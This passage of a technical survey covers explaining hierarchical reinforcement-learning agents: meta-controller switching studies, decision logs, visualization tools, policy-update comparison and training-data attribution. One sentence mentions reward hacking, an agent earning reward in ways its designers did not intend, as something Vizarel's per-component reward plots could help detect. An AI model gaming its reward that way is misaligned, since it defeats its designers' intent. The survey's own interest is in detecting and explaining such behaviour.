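All these methods produce a score for switching. In *A Score Is Not a Policy*, Chadha (2026) tested whether a score computed from the state can be treated as a reason based on the state. Her system is a small network that solves puzzles from ConceptARC-mini, a set of abstract reasoning tasks, by refining its answer in eight passes. A meta-controller sets a commitment, a direction in the network's hidden activations that steers the low level until the meta-controller replaces it. The meta-controller must set a commitment after the first pass, and after each of passes 2 to 7 it decides whether to keep or replace the current one.

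The meta-controller computes a score from six numbers and replaces the current commitment when the score exceeds a threshold. Three of the numbers describe the low level's total progress in the intended direction, its progress in the latest pass, and whether that progress is speeding up. The other three are how long the commitment has lasted, how strongly it steers the low level, and a signal of whether to stop. Chadha set the threshold without looking at accuracy, choosing it so that each puzzle used about two commitments on average.

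She trained the system three times with different random seeds. She then froze each trained network and ran it again, forcing the second commitment to come after a particular pass. The weights were the same in both conditions, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the timing. Accuracy is the average share of correct symbols in the answers.

| Training run | Learned timing | Best forced timing | Gap in points | Most common learned schedule |
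|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.70% | 48.75% (after pass 4) | −2.05 | Replace after pass 2 (99.2% of puzzles) |
| 1 | 48.61% | 48.95% (after pass 6) | −0.34 | Never replace (34.2%) |
| 2 | 47.49% | 47.55% (after pass 2) | −0.06 | Never replace (78.6%) |

No learned schedule beat the best forced one. Only the first gap is large, and comparing against the best of several forced schedules slightly favours the forced schedules, so the third result is effectively a tie. The budgets matched only on average. In run 2, the meta-controller must have used about five commitments on each puzzle where it replaced its commitment at all.

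Chadha concludes that three questions need separate answers:

- Does the score vary with the state?
- Does that variation change what the meta-controller does?
- Do those changes improve the outcome?

An early version of the network, saved after 96 training steps, shows that the score can vary with the state without changing the behaviour. Its score differed between puzzles at the same pass, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 the meta-controller kept its first commitment every time. In run 1 the behaviour did vary, with many different schedules across puzzles, but the outcome was no better than with a fixed clock. Liu and Jing's always-end agent provides a similar comparison for option-critic, except that they trained it separately instead of freezing one network. The gate of Kobayashi and colleagues still needs to be compared with one that opens at fixed intervals.

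### When the position in the sequence passes for a reason

In run 0, the pass number accounted for 96.8% of the variation in the score, and the rule "replace after pass 2" predicts the decision 99.2% of the time. Someone could still explain each replacement by the six inputs, for example by saying that progress had slowed, but this would make the decision sound more specific to the puzzle than it was.

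Chadha then examined when replacing the commitment would have helped in the short term. She ran the network from the same saved state, once with the old commitment and once with a new one, and compared the losses over the next pass and a brief look ahead. Keeping the old commitment was better in about 90% of 384 decisions. Replacing it was better in 12 of the 114 decisions she held out for testing, and all 12 came after pass 2.

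A predictor that knows only the pass number does very well on such data. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen "replace" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "keep" case, with ties counting half. If the 114 decisions come from 19 puzzles with six decisions each, then 19 of them follow pass 2, and 7 of those are "keep" cases. The other 95 "keep" cases come later. Each "replace" case outranks those 95 and ties with the 7, which gives

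(95 + 7 × 0.5) / 102 = 0.966

Chadha reports this figure, and a perfect value would be 1. But the predictor gives all 19 puzzles the same score after pass 2, so its scores can't show which of them needed a new commitment.

Comparing states at the same position avoids this problem. When Chadha removed the average for each pass, a small network that used the state predicted the remaining differences no better than a constant would, although adding the state helped somewhat in spotting the rare "replace" cases. If a meta-controller made the submarine surface every 200 steps, the oxygen would usually be low by then, and "it surfaced because oxygen was low" would fit almost every time. Filling the tank just before step 200 would show whether the oxygen matters.

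The short-term comparison was also misleading because it favoured replacement only after pass 2, which was the worst of the six possible times in run 0, judged by the final answers. A commitment can look better over the next pass and still lead to a worse result, so even a correct local reason may not justify a switch.

This evidence comes from one preprint on one very small architecture. The network never got a whole puzzle right, and the detailed tests cover only run 0. There was also little room to improve accuracy. By a slightly different measure, the best fixed clock reached 52.12%, and using the answers to choose the best time for every puzzle would have reached only 52.26%. The meta-controller also learned only from a commitment's effect on the next pass, whereas option-critic estimates the whole future return. The experiment therefore supports using the three questions as a test but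 does not show that learned switching is generally worthless.

### Paying for further thought

An earlier system did better against a fixed schedule. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017), a spaceship can fire its thrusters once and has to reach its mothership 11 time steps later, while the gravity of up to five planets bends its path. One network proposes a thrust. A meta-controller then decides whether to carry it out or first consult an "expert", a model that predicts where the ship would end up. After each consultation, the first network proposes a new thrust. The meta-controller therefore decides when to stop a computation rather than when to end a skill.

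Each consultation has an explicit price τ (tau), and the meta-controller learns to minimise

total loss = task loss + the sum of τ over all consultations

Suppose one more consultation would reduce the expected task loss from 0.12 to 0.09 but add a penalty of 0.05 (invented numbers). Acting now is better because the penalty is larger than the 0.03 reduction in loss. As with option-critic, training rewards choices that follow this comparison, but the trained network outputs probabilities for acting and consulting without calculating the penalty or the reduction.

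The meta-controller consulted less when the penalty for each consultation was higher, and more in scenes that were harder for an agent that acted at once. Hamrick and colleagues also compared it with agents that always made a fixed number of consultations. Its total loss was lower than that of the best fixed agent, by a median of 11% with a learned simulator and 15% with an exact one. They trained the fixed agents separately, so this comparison is less controlled than Chadha's, which used frozen networks, but it does indicate that adapting the number of consultations to the scene improved the outcome.

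The advantage mostly disappeared when the meta-controller could choose between two experts, one of them much less accurate. Only 9% of the versions, trained with different penalties for consulting the experts, beat the best fixed agent. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this partly to a training term that rewards the meta-controller for keeping its choices random. When the penalties were high, the meta-controller should always have acted at once, but this term encouraged it to keep consulting. Explaining such a consultation by saying that the scene was difficult would be plausible but false.

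## Showing internal state and performance to people

An engineer can check an explanation such as "it surfaced because oxygen was low" only if the agent recorded the oxygen level and its other options at the time. A log with one entry per high-level decision records both, whereas the usual training curve shows only total return. The log can also be used to chart how the agent's choices change over time.

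### What to record at each decision

For a meta-controller that rates its goals, each entry needs these fields:

- a summary of the state, such as the oxygen level and whether a diver is within reach
- every available goal and its value
- the chosen goal and its margin, which is its value minus that of the runner-up
- the number of steps for which the skill ran
- the reason it ended
- whether it reached its subgoal
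- the reward the agent collected meanwhile
- the version of the policy that made the choice

The log needs a separate field for why a skill ended, because a rescue can end with the diver aboard, with the loss of a life, or because the meta-controller picked another skill. *Discovering Temporal Structure* notes that termination functions may be neural networks or ordinary code. If the function is code, the log can record the condition that ended the skill, but if it is a network, the log can record only the probability of ending.

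The log should also mark random choices, since the values do not explain them. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes an earlier tool, DQNViz, that marks which individual actions were random. If the meta-controller chooses a skill at every step, as in NEXUS, the log can merge consecutive steps with the same skill into one entry.

### Six decisions in the submarine game

In this invented log, policy version A made the first three decisions and version B the last three. Values are in the order fight, rescue, surface. Every skill reached its subgoal, so the table omits that field.

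| No. | Version | Oxygen | Diver in reach | Values | Choice | Margin | Steps | Ended because | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | yes | 51, 59, 20 | rescue | 8 | 30 | diver aboard | 40 |
| 2 | A | 60 | no | 60, 32, 41 | fight | 19 | 40 | enemy destroyed | 60 |
| 3 | A | 15 | yes | 30, 34, 72 | surface | 38 | 30 | at the surface | 20 |
| 4 | B | 90 | yes | 63, 59, 20 | fight | 4 | 35 | enemy destroyed | 50 |
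| 5 | B | 60 | yes | 66, 58, 40 | fight | 8 | 35 | enemy destroyed | 50 |
| 6 | B | 15 | yes | 31, 33, 73 | surface | 40 | 30 | at the surface | 20 |

Both versions earned 120 points in 100 steps, so a curve of total return would be flat. Yet version B rescued nobody, although a diver was within reach at all three of its decisions. Some charts of the same log would reveal this and others would not:

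| Chart | Version A | Version B | Does the change show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 120 | 120 | No |
| Subgoal success, all skills | 100% | 100% | No |
| Average skill duration | 33.3 steps | 33.3 steps | No |
| Average margin | 21.7 | 17.3 | Not clearly |
| Share of steps: fight, rescue, surface | 40%, 30%, 30% | 70%, 0%, 30% | Yes |
| Points: fight, rescue, surface | 60, 40, 20 | 100, 0, 20 | Yes |

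The chart of skill shares shows which skills the meta-controller relies on, including cases where it uses only one. But the rescue share would also fall if there were fewer divers to rescue. Counting only decisions with a diver in reach rules this out. Version A chose rescue in one of two such decisions, and version B in none of three. If version B still chose rescue half the time, it would never choose it in three decisions one time in eight by chance, so a real chart needs many more entries.

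Subgoal success measures whether the low level can achieve the subgoals the meta-controller sets. If rescues fail more often while their share of the meta-controller's choices stays the same, the rescue skill is the likely problem. But this chart covers only skills that the meta-controller picks, so it shows no new failures for a skill that is no longer used. If the software carries the last known value forward, a rescue line that was at 100% stays there after the meta-controller stops picking rescue.

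A separate distribution of durations for each skill is more useful than a single average, because an average of 33 steps can come from skills that all run for about 33 steps or from a mix of very short and very long ones. In this example, version B's row for rescue would be empty.

Margins show how close each choice was. The average isn't very informative here, but decisions 1 and 4 can be compared directly because they have the same state summary. Rescue is worth 59 in both, while the value of fighting rises from 51 to 63, and the log doesn't show why. The summary may omit a relevant detail, such as a shark being closer in decision 4.

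The chart of points per skill can mislead when rewards arrive late. If the game gave points for divers only at the surface, the chart would show those points under surfacing, and rescue would look worthless even under version A. Splitting the reward by type avoids this. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested charts that split an agent's expected reward by type, in a Pac-Man game and a highway simulation. In both, the charts helped participants judge which rewards the agent preferred. Adding scenes of the agent's behaviour brought no further overall improvement.

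### Decisions as a graph

SymbXRL, a tool for mobile networks, draws an agent's decisions as a graph. Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025), in *SymbXRL*, applied it to an agent that does "network slicing", which means dividing a base station's capacity among different kinds of traffic. The tool works in three steps:

1. It translates numbers into symbols. A large increase in the number of users, for example, becomes inc(users, Q4), where Q4 is the top quarter of the values seen.
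2. It counts how often each symbol occurs and which symbols occur together.
3. It draws each symbolic action as a point and each transition between actions as an arrow, weighted by frequency.

Because it uses symbols, the graph for the slicing agent needs at most 180 points, compared with 31,752 for EXPLORA, an earlier tool that uses the raw numbers. The graphs also make it easy to compare agents. In a second task, an agent decides which users to serve at the same time. For one group of users, a version trained with deep Q-learning scheduled close to the maximum number 58% of the time and had a 90% chance of doing so again at the next decision. A version trained with another method kept moving between several points on its graph.

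IMDEA Networks' *SymbXRL Dashboard* puts these graphs next to network measurements over time and the most frequent chains of three decisions. It also gives a score for "explanation stability":

stability = 1 − average change in the arrows' probabilities since the last checkpoint

In the submarine log's graph, each point is a skill. Version A always goes from rescue to fight and from fight to surface. After fighting, version B fights again half the time and surfaces half the time. If a missing arrow counts as zero, the three arrows change by 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average change is 0.67, so stability is 1 − 0.67, or 33%.

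The update would therefore show up as a dip in the score. The dashboard presents a dip as a sign that the picture is "still evolving", but here the policy has changed, which is why the log needs a version number. A score of 100% does not establish that the explanations are reliable, although the dashboard presents it that way. A graph can be perfectly stable even if its symbols leave out the fact that drives the agent's choices.

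Duttagupta and colleagues judged the clarity of the explanations themselves, without a user study. They also measured whether the stored records could improve the agent's decisions. When a similar past state had led to a better result, the tool replaced the agent's action with the one taken in that state. This raised the total reward by a median of 11.76%, compared with 0.07% for METIS, a method based on decision trees. The gain shows that the records contain useful information about rewards, but not that the graph explains the agent's choices faithfully, since looking up which past actions led to better results would help even if the explanations were unfaithful.

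### From a curve to the situation behind it

A curve can show when something changed without showing what the agent faced at that moment. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Deshpande's (2020) master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes Vizarel, a tool that displays the corresponding image of the environment when the user points at a moment on a curve.

One of Vizarel's curves plots the size of the temporal-difference error, which measures how far the agent's forecast was from what happened next. For a meta-controller, this error is the term in square brackets in the Q-learning update for skills. Suppose version B expected 63 from fighting, but the discounted reward and the discounted value of the next state added up to 48. The error would be −15, and an engineer could open that scene to see what the forecast missed. Another view draws stored states as points on a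 plane, with larger points for larger errors. Selecting a group of points shows the distribution of actions or rewards in those states. Vizarel can also plot each reward component separately, which Deshpande suggests could alert researchers to reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

In a survey, users of reinforcement learning rated how much they thought Vizarel would help them. The averages were 7.5 out of 10 for finding bugs, 7.0 for finding improvements and 8.0 for checking whether an algorithm works as intended. Deshpande calls these results preliminary and doesn't give the number of participants. The questions were hypothetical, and Deshpande leaves testing with real debugging tasks to future work.

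### Pictures of memory

DRLViz, a tool built by Jaunet and colleagues, displays the memory of an agent's recurrent network. The agent moves through the 3D game *Doom* and has to collect four items in a fixed order. Its memory consists of 128 numbers, which the tool draws as a heat map with one row per number and one column per time step. Timelines below the heat map show facts from the game, such as whether an item is in view. Another view uses the t-SNE method to place similar memory states close together on a plane.

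Three experts explored the data for 35 minutes each. One of them had designed the agent and the task and helped build the tool. All three found the t-SNE view most useful. They concluded that the agent goes after one item at a time. Pursuing items this way would be close to having subgoals, although the agent has no meta-controller.

One expert noticed a row that changed from blue to orange when the green armour came into view, and thought it recorded having seen that armour. The red armour had been in view from the start of that episode. In another episode, no armour was in view at first and the row was inactive, so he decided that it recorded having seen any armour. He added that it recorded having picked up the green armour too, because it stayed orange afterwards even with the red armour in view. Jaunet and colleagues warn that their tool can suggest such hypotheses but can't confirm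 or refute them. Probes and interventions can test them.

The rows that stand out may not be the important ones. DRLViz can sort them by activation, on the assumption that the most active rows are the most involved in decisions. But the network multiplies each number by a learned weight when it computes the score of an action:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Suppose a bright row has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.01, and a pale row has an activation of 0.1 and a weight of 2. The bright row adds only 0.009, while the pale row adds 0.2. A row can also influence later decisions by changing the network's memory.

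In an easier task, Jaunet and colleagues tested an agent whose memory held 512 numbers. They set the less active half to zero and ran 100 episodes. The agent survived for an average of 494 steps instead of 504 and collected about as many health packs as before. Half the rows in its heat map therefore showed numbers that hardly affected its overall performance. The test does not show whether the agent still made the same individual decisions.

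Derived measures need similar care. DRLViz plots the "ambiguity" of a decision, from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure), as 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities. With the agent's five actions, that variance can't exceed 0.16, so the formula gives 0.84 even when the agent is completely certain. The paper interprets high ambiguity at a dead end as possible hesitation. Even if ambiguity rises at every dead end, that would not show that uncertainty made the agent turn around, because seeing the wall could have caused both the uncertainty and the turn.

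### Clusters that play no part in the choice

A two-dimensional plot of a high-dimensional memory always leaves something out. Suppose a meta-controller's memory has three activations. The first is near 10 or −10 depending on depth, the second is near 10 or −10 depending on the number of enemies, and the third lies between −1 and 1 and alone determines whether the submarine surfaces. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common projection method, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show four clusters based on the first two activations and omit the third. A viewer might wrongly conclude that depth and the number of enemies determine when the submarine surfaces.

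Saulières describes researchers who found clusters in a deep Q-network's activations and inferred that the network had learned to group states hierarchically. Their inference may be correct, but clusters alone cannot show that the network uses the groups to choose actions.

*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) plotted a hierarchical agent's subgoal space with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. All three plots supported the claim that the subgoal space reflects how places in the environment connect. Their agreement makes the pattern less likely to be an artefact of one method, but only an intervention could show whether the pattern affects the agent's choices.

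### Newer tools

Searches up to October 2026 found no interactive tool built specifically for hierarchical agents. Saulières lists only ten works on visual analysis, five of which are interactive toolkits from 2017 to 2021. Among newer tools, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) helps people compare groups of agent behaviours when giving feedback, and *UNIPO* (2026) explains the algorithms used to fine-tune language models.

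*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that could be adapted more easily. EARL records an agent's actions as they happen and searches for a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For decision 4 in the submarine log, it might find what would have to change in the scene for version B to rescue the diver.

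Gajcin and colleagues tested four search methods on 100 situations from a simulated bike-sharing system, where an agent moves bikes between five stations. Each method found an alternative for 99% of the situations. Three took 35 to 191 seconds on average. The fourth needed many hours of training and then took less than a millisecond, but 18% of its alternatives broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The researchers call the share that obeyed the rules "plausibility". It measures whether a situation is possible, not whether people find the explanation convincing, and no users took part in the evaluation.

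Research on hierarchical agents mostly offers static figures. A figure in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) shows an agent that spreads influence through a network. The agent targets the best-connected points under one subgoal and a dense local community under another. According to the paper, the subgoals are still learned abstractions, not a vocabulary that people designed.

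### Do the displays help people?

An earlier survey, also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers and warned that an explanation isn't useful just because people believe it is. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) supports this warning. Participants tried to identify an agent's goal in *Ms. Pacman* using one of four explanation methods. They did better than guessing with only one of the methods, and were generally overconfident. How easy they found an explanation to understand did not correlate with their accuracy. Ratings like those for Vizarel are therefore weak evidence that a tool will help people find bugs.

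*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) introduced XRL-DINE, a tool for software that adjusts itself while running. It combines two earlier techniques to show why the software made certain decisions at important moments. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) reported a stronger test, in which 54 software engineers solved tasks with the tool. The study measured their performance separately from how useful and easy to use they found it.

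Researchers can plant errors in an agent's behavior and count how many of them people find. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) overrode an agent's decisions at 10 time steps in each task and asked developers to spot the changes. It measured the share of planted errors that developers found and the share of their reports that were false alarms. The same design would suit a dashboard for meta-controllers. Researchers could replace some diver rescues with fights, keep the total return steady, and count how many people notice the missing rescues.

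## Explaining what a policy update changed and what caused it

In the invented submarine log, the meta-controller stopped rescuing divers between versions A and B, although its score stayed the same. To explain this policy update, an engineer has to describe how the behavior changed and find what in the training caused the change. Running both versions is enough to describe the change, but finding its cause requires training records, such as the episodes in each batch and the learning steps that used them.

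### Showing people both versions

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people can tell whether an update helped. Their agent walks across a grid with coloured balls, lava and a goal. A blue ball is worth 4 points and a green one 2, while a red ball costs 2 points, lava 3 and each step 0.1. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected any move they disagreed with. The system then produced a new policy. The researchers warned participants that updates can make an agent worse, and compared four ways of presenting the update:

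- a message announcing it, after which the new policy took over automatically
- both policies side by side on the board where the participant had given feedback
- both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18
- both policies on the board where their scores differed most

In the last three groups, participants could accept or reject the update. The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed data from 280. They counted a policy as better if it had a higher average score over the 18 boards.

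When the update did not improve the agent, participants who saw the board with the largest score difference judged correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw only the feedback board were correct 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of these updates. The two groups differed little on updates that helped. For those updates, however, participants who saw the feedback board were better at judging the effect on that board, with 89.8% correct compared with 77.7% for the largest-difference group.

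Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw demonstrations. The feedback-board group gave higher ratings for seeing how their corrections had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55), although they missed more of the harmful updates. Their trust in updates had some basis. In the group that received only a message, the new policy was better on average in 65% of comparisons, so a person who approved every update would have been right about that often.

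For each "update" in this study, the system chose among six policies that the researchers had trained in advance with different preferences about balls and lava, rather than training the agent further. It picked the policy that best matched the participant's corrections from among those close to the current one. Such policies differ visibly, whereas a learning step may change an agent's choices only slightly or only in rare situations.

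Choosing the board by score can also mislead people, because a policy that is slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on one may look like a failure if they see only that one. The method might find nothing in the submarine log, since both versions earn 120 points. An engineer would do better to look for scenes where the two versions choose different skills, such as one with a full oxygen tank and a diver within reach.

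### Updates with a short description

Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, search for such scenes automatically and turn them into a written comparison:

1. Find the diverging states. In these, the old and new policies most likely take different actions, or take the same action with clearly different probabilities. The most likely next state, or its probability, must also differ, so a detour that ends in the same place does not count.
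2. Train a simple rule-based classifier to separate the diverging states from the rest. Its rules describe the regions where behaviour changed.
3. Estimate what the change does to the outcomes that users care about, which may include some that the reward ignores.

To avoid checking every possible state, the method follows a policy until it reaches a diverging state, then splits the run in two and follows each policy separately. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of splits, so the user sets a limit.

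For the submarine, the explanation might read "when a diver is in reach and oxygen is plentiful, the submarine now fights instead of rescuing; the score stays the same, but fewer divers are rescued". The drop in rescues appears only if someone lists rescued divers as an outcome. This method suits meta-controllers because they choose among a few skills, and choose less often than the low level chooses moves.

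If two policies differ almost everywhere, even a good description becomes too long to read. Yao and colleagues therefore restrict the update itself. They attach a cost to each departure from the old policy and look for

the highest expected reward, subject to: expected total cost of the changes ≤ κ

A small κ (kappa) permits few changes. In a small discrete problem and a two-dimensional navigation task, this produced policies with shorter descriptions than ordinary optimisation did. However, the agent may have to give up a better policy because explaining it would take too long.

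The budget limits length only indirectly. It applies to a total added up along a run, so a change in a state that the agent visits ten times counts ten times, while changes in rarely visited states add almost nothing. An update could stay within budget and still need many rules for rare situations, which may be the ones that matter in a safety review.

### The smallest change that reaches a given score

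Another way to judge an update is to compare it with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the score. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, compute such a policy π by minimising

|J(π) − target| + k × D(π₀, π)

J(π) is the policy's expected return and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy π₀, averaged over the states the agent visits. A larger k keeps the new policy closer to the original. The target may be higher or lower than the current return, so the method can also be used to look for a small change that would ruin the agent's performance.

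The algorithm plays episodes, estimates the return and stops if the estimate is close enough to the target. Otherwise it adjusts the weights and tries again. Because the second term can stop the policy from reaching the target, the algorithm regularly replaces π₀ with the latest version. D then measures the distance from a recent version instead of the original. The final policy may therefore be further from the original than necessary, so the "smallest change" is the aim but isn't guaranteed.

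Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method in five standard environments. Its output is another neural network, so someone still has to describe how it differs from the original, for instance by listing the states where the two choose differently. Comparing a real update with a counterfactual policy could still be useful. Suppose a new meta-controller scores 10 points more than the old one and chooses differently in 40% of states, while a counterfactual policy gains the same 10 points by changing its choices in only 5%. The gain then does not explain most of the new meta-controller's changes, because far fewer were enough to achieve it.

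### Did the meta-controller change, or the skills?

In a hierarchical agent, an update can change the meta-controller, the skills or both. An engineer who has kept the old version can separate these with a crossing test, which runs every combination of old and new parts. It is the two-by-two design familiar from experimental statistics. The following average returns are invented:

| | Old skills | New skills |
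|---|---|---|
| Old meta-controller | 50 | 47 |
| New meta-controller | 52 | 60 |

The complete update raised the return by 10. The new meta-controller alone adds 2, and the new skills alone subtract 3, which together would make −1. The remaining 11 points are the interaction:

60 − 52 − 47 + 50 = 11

Almost all of the gain thus depends on the two parts working together. The new rescue skill might, for example, reach deeper divers but take longer. The old meta-controller starts rescues with too little oxygen for the longer trip, and the submarine loses lives. The new one starts them only with a full tank, which helps a great deal on long trips but hardly at all on short ones.

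The new skills do worse than the old ones under the old meta-controller, but better under the new one. The contribution of each change therefore depends on which is introduced first. If the new meta-controller comes first, it seems to contribute 2 points and the new skills 8. If the new skills come first, they seem to contribute −3 points and the new meta-controller 13. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 7.5 points to the meta-controller and 2.5 to the skills. These averages add up to the total gain of 10 points, but they do not predict what happens if an engineer undoes only one of the two changes. Restoring the old skills would lose 8 points, and restoring the old meta-controller would lose 13.

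The test needs many episodes, because the interaction combines the errors of four averages. If each average has a standard error of 2 and the runs are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 4. An interaction of 11 would be fairly convincing, but one of 5 would not.

The swap does not work for some agents, because the two levels may share network layers or skill number 2 may have become a different skill in the new version. If skills have their own termination conditions, replacing the skills also changes when the agent switches between them. An engineer interested in timing would then have to swap the termination conditions separately and run eight combinations.

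The same runs can explain a change in behaviour that doesn't affect the return. If rescues disappear with the new meta-controller and old skills, the meta-controller's policy has changed. If they disappear with the old meta-controller and new skills, the meta-controller is probably facing different situations, for instance because the new fighting skill leaves the submarine far from any diver.

### How one learning step divides among episodes

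Once the crossing test points to the meta-controller, we can ask which experiences changed it. For the simplest kind of learning step, we can answer this exactly.

Many meta-controllers compute a probability for each skill and learn by policy gradient, which moves the network's weights in the direction that increases the expected return J most steeply. J is the sum, over every possible episode e, of its probability P(e) times its return R(e). Changing the weights changes the probabilities of episodes but not their returns. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

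slope of J = E[ R(e) × slope of ln P(e) ]

P(e) is the product of the probabilities of the meta-controller's skill choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the skills stay fixed, the environment's terms do not depend on the meta-controller's weights, so they drop out, leaving one term for each choice.

The agent estimates the average from the N episodes it has played. It usually replaces R(e) with each choice's estimated advantage A over the average choice, because this makes the result less noisy. With a learning rate α, the weights change by

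(α / N) × sum over episodes [ sum over choices in the episode of A × slope of ln π(g | s) ]

Everything in the square brackets comes from one episode, so the whole update is the sum of the episodes' individual contributions.

Suppose the submarine's meta-controller has to choose one of three skills in a particular state. It gives each skill a score called a logit, then uses the softmax function to make each skill's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. The logits start equal, so each skill has a probability of 1/3. If π is the chosen skill's probability, the slope of ln π is 1 − 1/3 with respect to that skill's logit and −1/3 with respect to each of the other two.

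The agent plays three episodes with one choice each. It surfaces once, with an advantage of +2, and fights twice, with advantages of −1 and +0.5. Before multiplication by the learning rate and division by N, the episodes move the logits as follows:

| Episode | Surface | Fight | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaced, advantage +2 | +1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Fought, advantage −1 | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
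| Fought, advantage +0.5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| Total | +1.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

If the agent adds a tenth of these totals to its logits, the probability of surfacing rises from 33.3% to 38.5%. It rises mostly because surfacing went well, but more than a fifth of the change in the surfacing logit comes from an episode in which the submarine fought and did badly. Without that episode, the probability would have reached only 37.3%.

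The probability of rescuing falls to 31.5% although the agent never tried a rescue, so a failed rescue can't explain the drop. In a neural network, the effects spread further because many states share the same weights, and even an episode that never came near this state can change the agent's choice in it.

A meta-controller that always picks the highest Q-value changes its choice only when one value overtakes another, which makes the cause of a change harder to explain. In the submarine log, the Q-value for rescue stays at 59 while the Q-value for fighting rises from 51 to 63. If twelve learning steps each added 1, the choice would switch from rescue to fighting at the ninth. That step would have contributed no more than each of the eight before it, so an explanation that named only the ninth step would be misleading.

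### Where the sum stops being exact

Most current agents use more complicated learning steps. PPO, one of the baselines for NEXUS, limits how far an update can go. For each choice it computes r, the new probability of the chosen skill divided by the old one, and maximises the smaller of

r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The clip function keeps r within the given range. With ε = 0.2, the surfacing episode stops changing the logits once the probability of surfacing passes 1.2 × 1/3, or 40%. How soon that happens depends partly on the other episodes, so one can no longer calculate an episode's share of the update from that episode alone.

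PPO also goes over the same batch several times. The first learning step changes the probabilities, so each episode's next contribution depends on how the other episodes have already changed them.

A less visible problem is that, with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, an episode's share of the slope can differ from its effect on the weights. Adam keeps running averages of past slopes and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this moves every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the slope. If the logits in the example were the weights, removing the failed fight, whose share was 0.33, would lower the surface logit's total from 1.50 to 1.17, but the logit would still rise by the same amount on that step. Later steps also carry over effects from earlier batches.

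In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much modelling the optimiser improves estimates of a training example's effect. They left single examples out of a learning step, repeated the rest of the training and compared the actual effects with the estimates. For the language model GPT-2, trained with the Adam variant AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001, estimates that assumed plain gradient steps had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the actual effects. Estimates that modelled AdamW reached 0.73, but they became less accurate with higher learning rates and with more training after the example. For a small image classifier at a learning rate of 0.001, the correlations were only 0.02 and 0.09. None of these models was trained by reinforcement learning, but many reinforcement learning agents use the same optimisers.

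For a single update, an engineer can measure an episode's effect directly instead of estimating it. If she has saved the old weights, the batch, the optimiser's running averages and the random seed, she can repeat the update with that episode left out and see what changes. She can test a change of reward the same way, by recomputing the advantages under the old reward and repeating the update. Estimates are useful when there are thousands of episodes or hundreds of updates, because this method then takes a lot of computation.

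### Tracing behaviour to training data

Estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour is called data attribution. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, present the first such method for online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from data that it collects itself. They examine one training round at a time, because within a round the data stay fixed. A record is one step of experience with its state, action, reward and estimated advantage. Each record gets the score

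(slope of f) · (slope of the record's own learning objective)

added up over the learning steps that used it. The function f stands for whatever needs explaining. To find out why an agent became more likely to surface in a certain state, one sets f to the logarithm of that probability. For the three episodes above, this gives +1.33, +0.33 and −0.17, the same numbers as in the table. Another choice of f stands for the return and separates helpful records from harmful ones.

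In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, more or less regardless of the traffic. These early rounds would not fit the natural explanation that the agent learned to brake from near-collisions. Later, the most influential records came from situations that resembled the one being explained. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise.

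Records that harmed learning tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In a small grid game, the researchers played many continuations from the same state and action to get a more accurate estimate. For a large share of the most harmful records, the agent's original estimate had the opposite sign from the more accurate one. A meta-controller may therefore come to choose fighting more often because it overestimated the advantage of a few fights, even if fighting never increased its reward.

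Hu and colleagues also removed records scored as harmful during training, and their agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training, depending on the environment. Removing records at random gave worse results than standard training, so the scores do carry some information about the data. But this experiment tests groups of records, not individual ones. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some, which the researchers attribute to the records' effects not simply adding up. They acknowledge that their method treats Adam as plain gradient descent and that its scores can't be clearly interpreted as measuring what would have happened without a record.

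### What would have happened without the episode

That interpretation is hard partly because a changed policy collects different data. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. A replay asks what would happen if the agent skipped the learning effect of one episode but then learned from the same later data as before, while an intervention asks what would happen if it then collected its own data.

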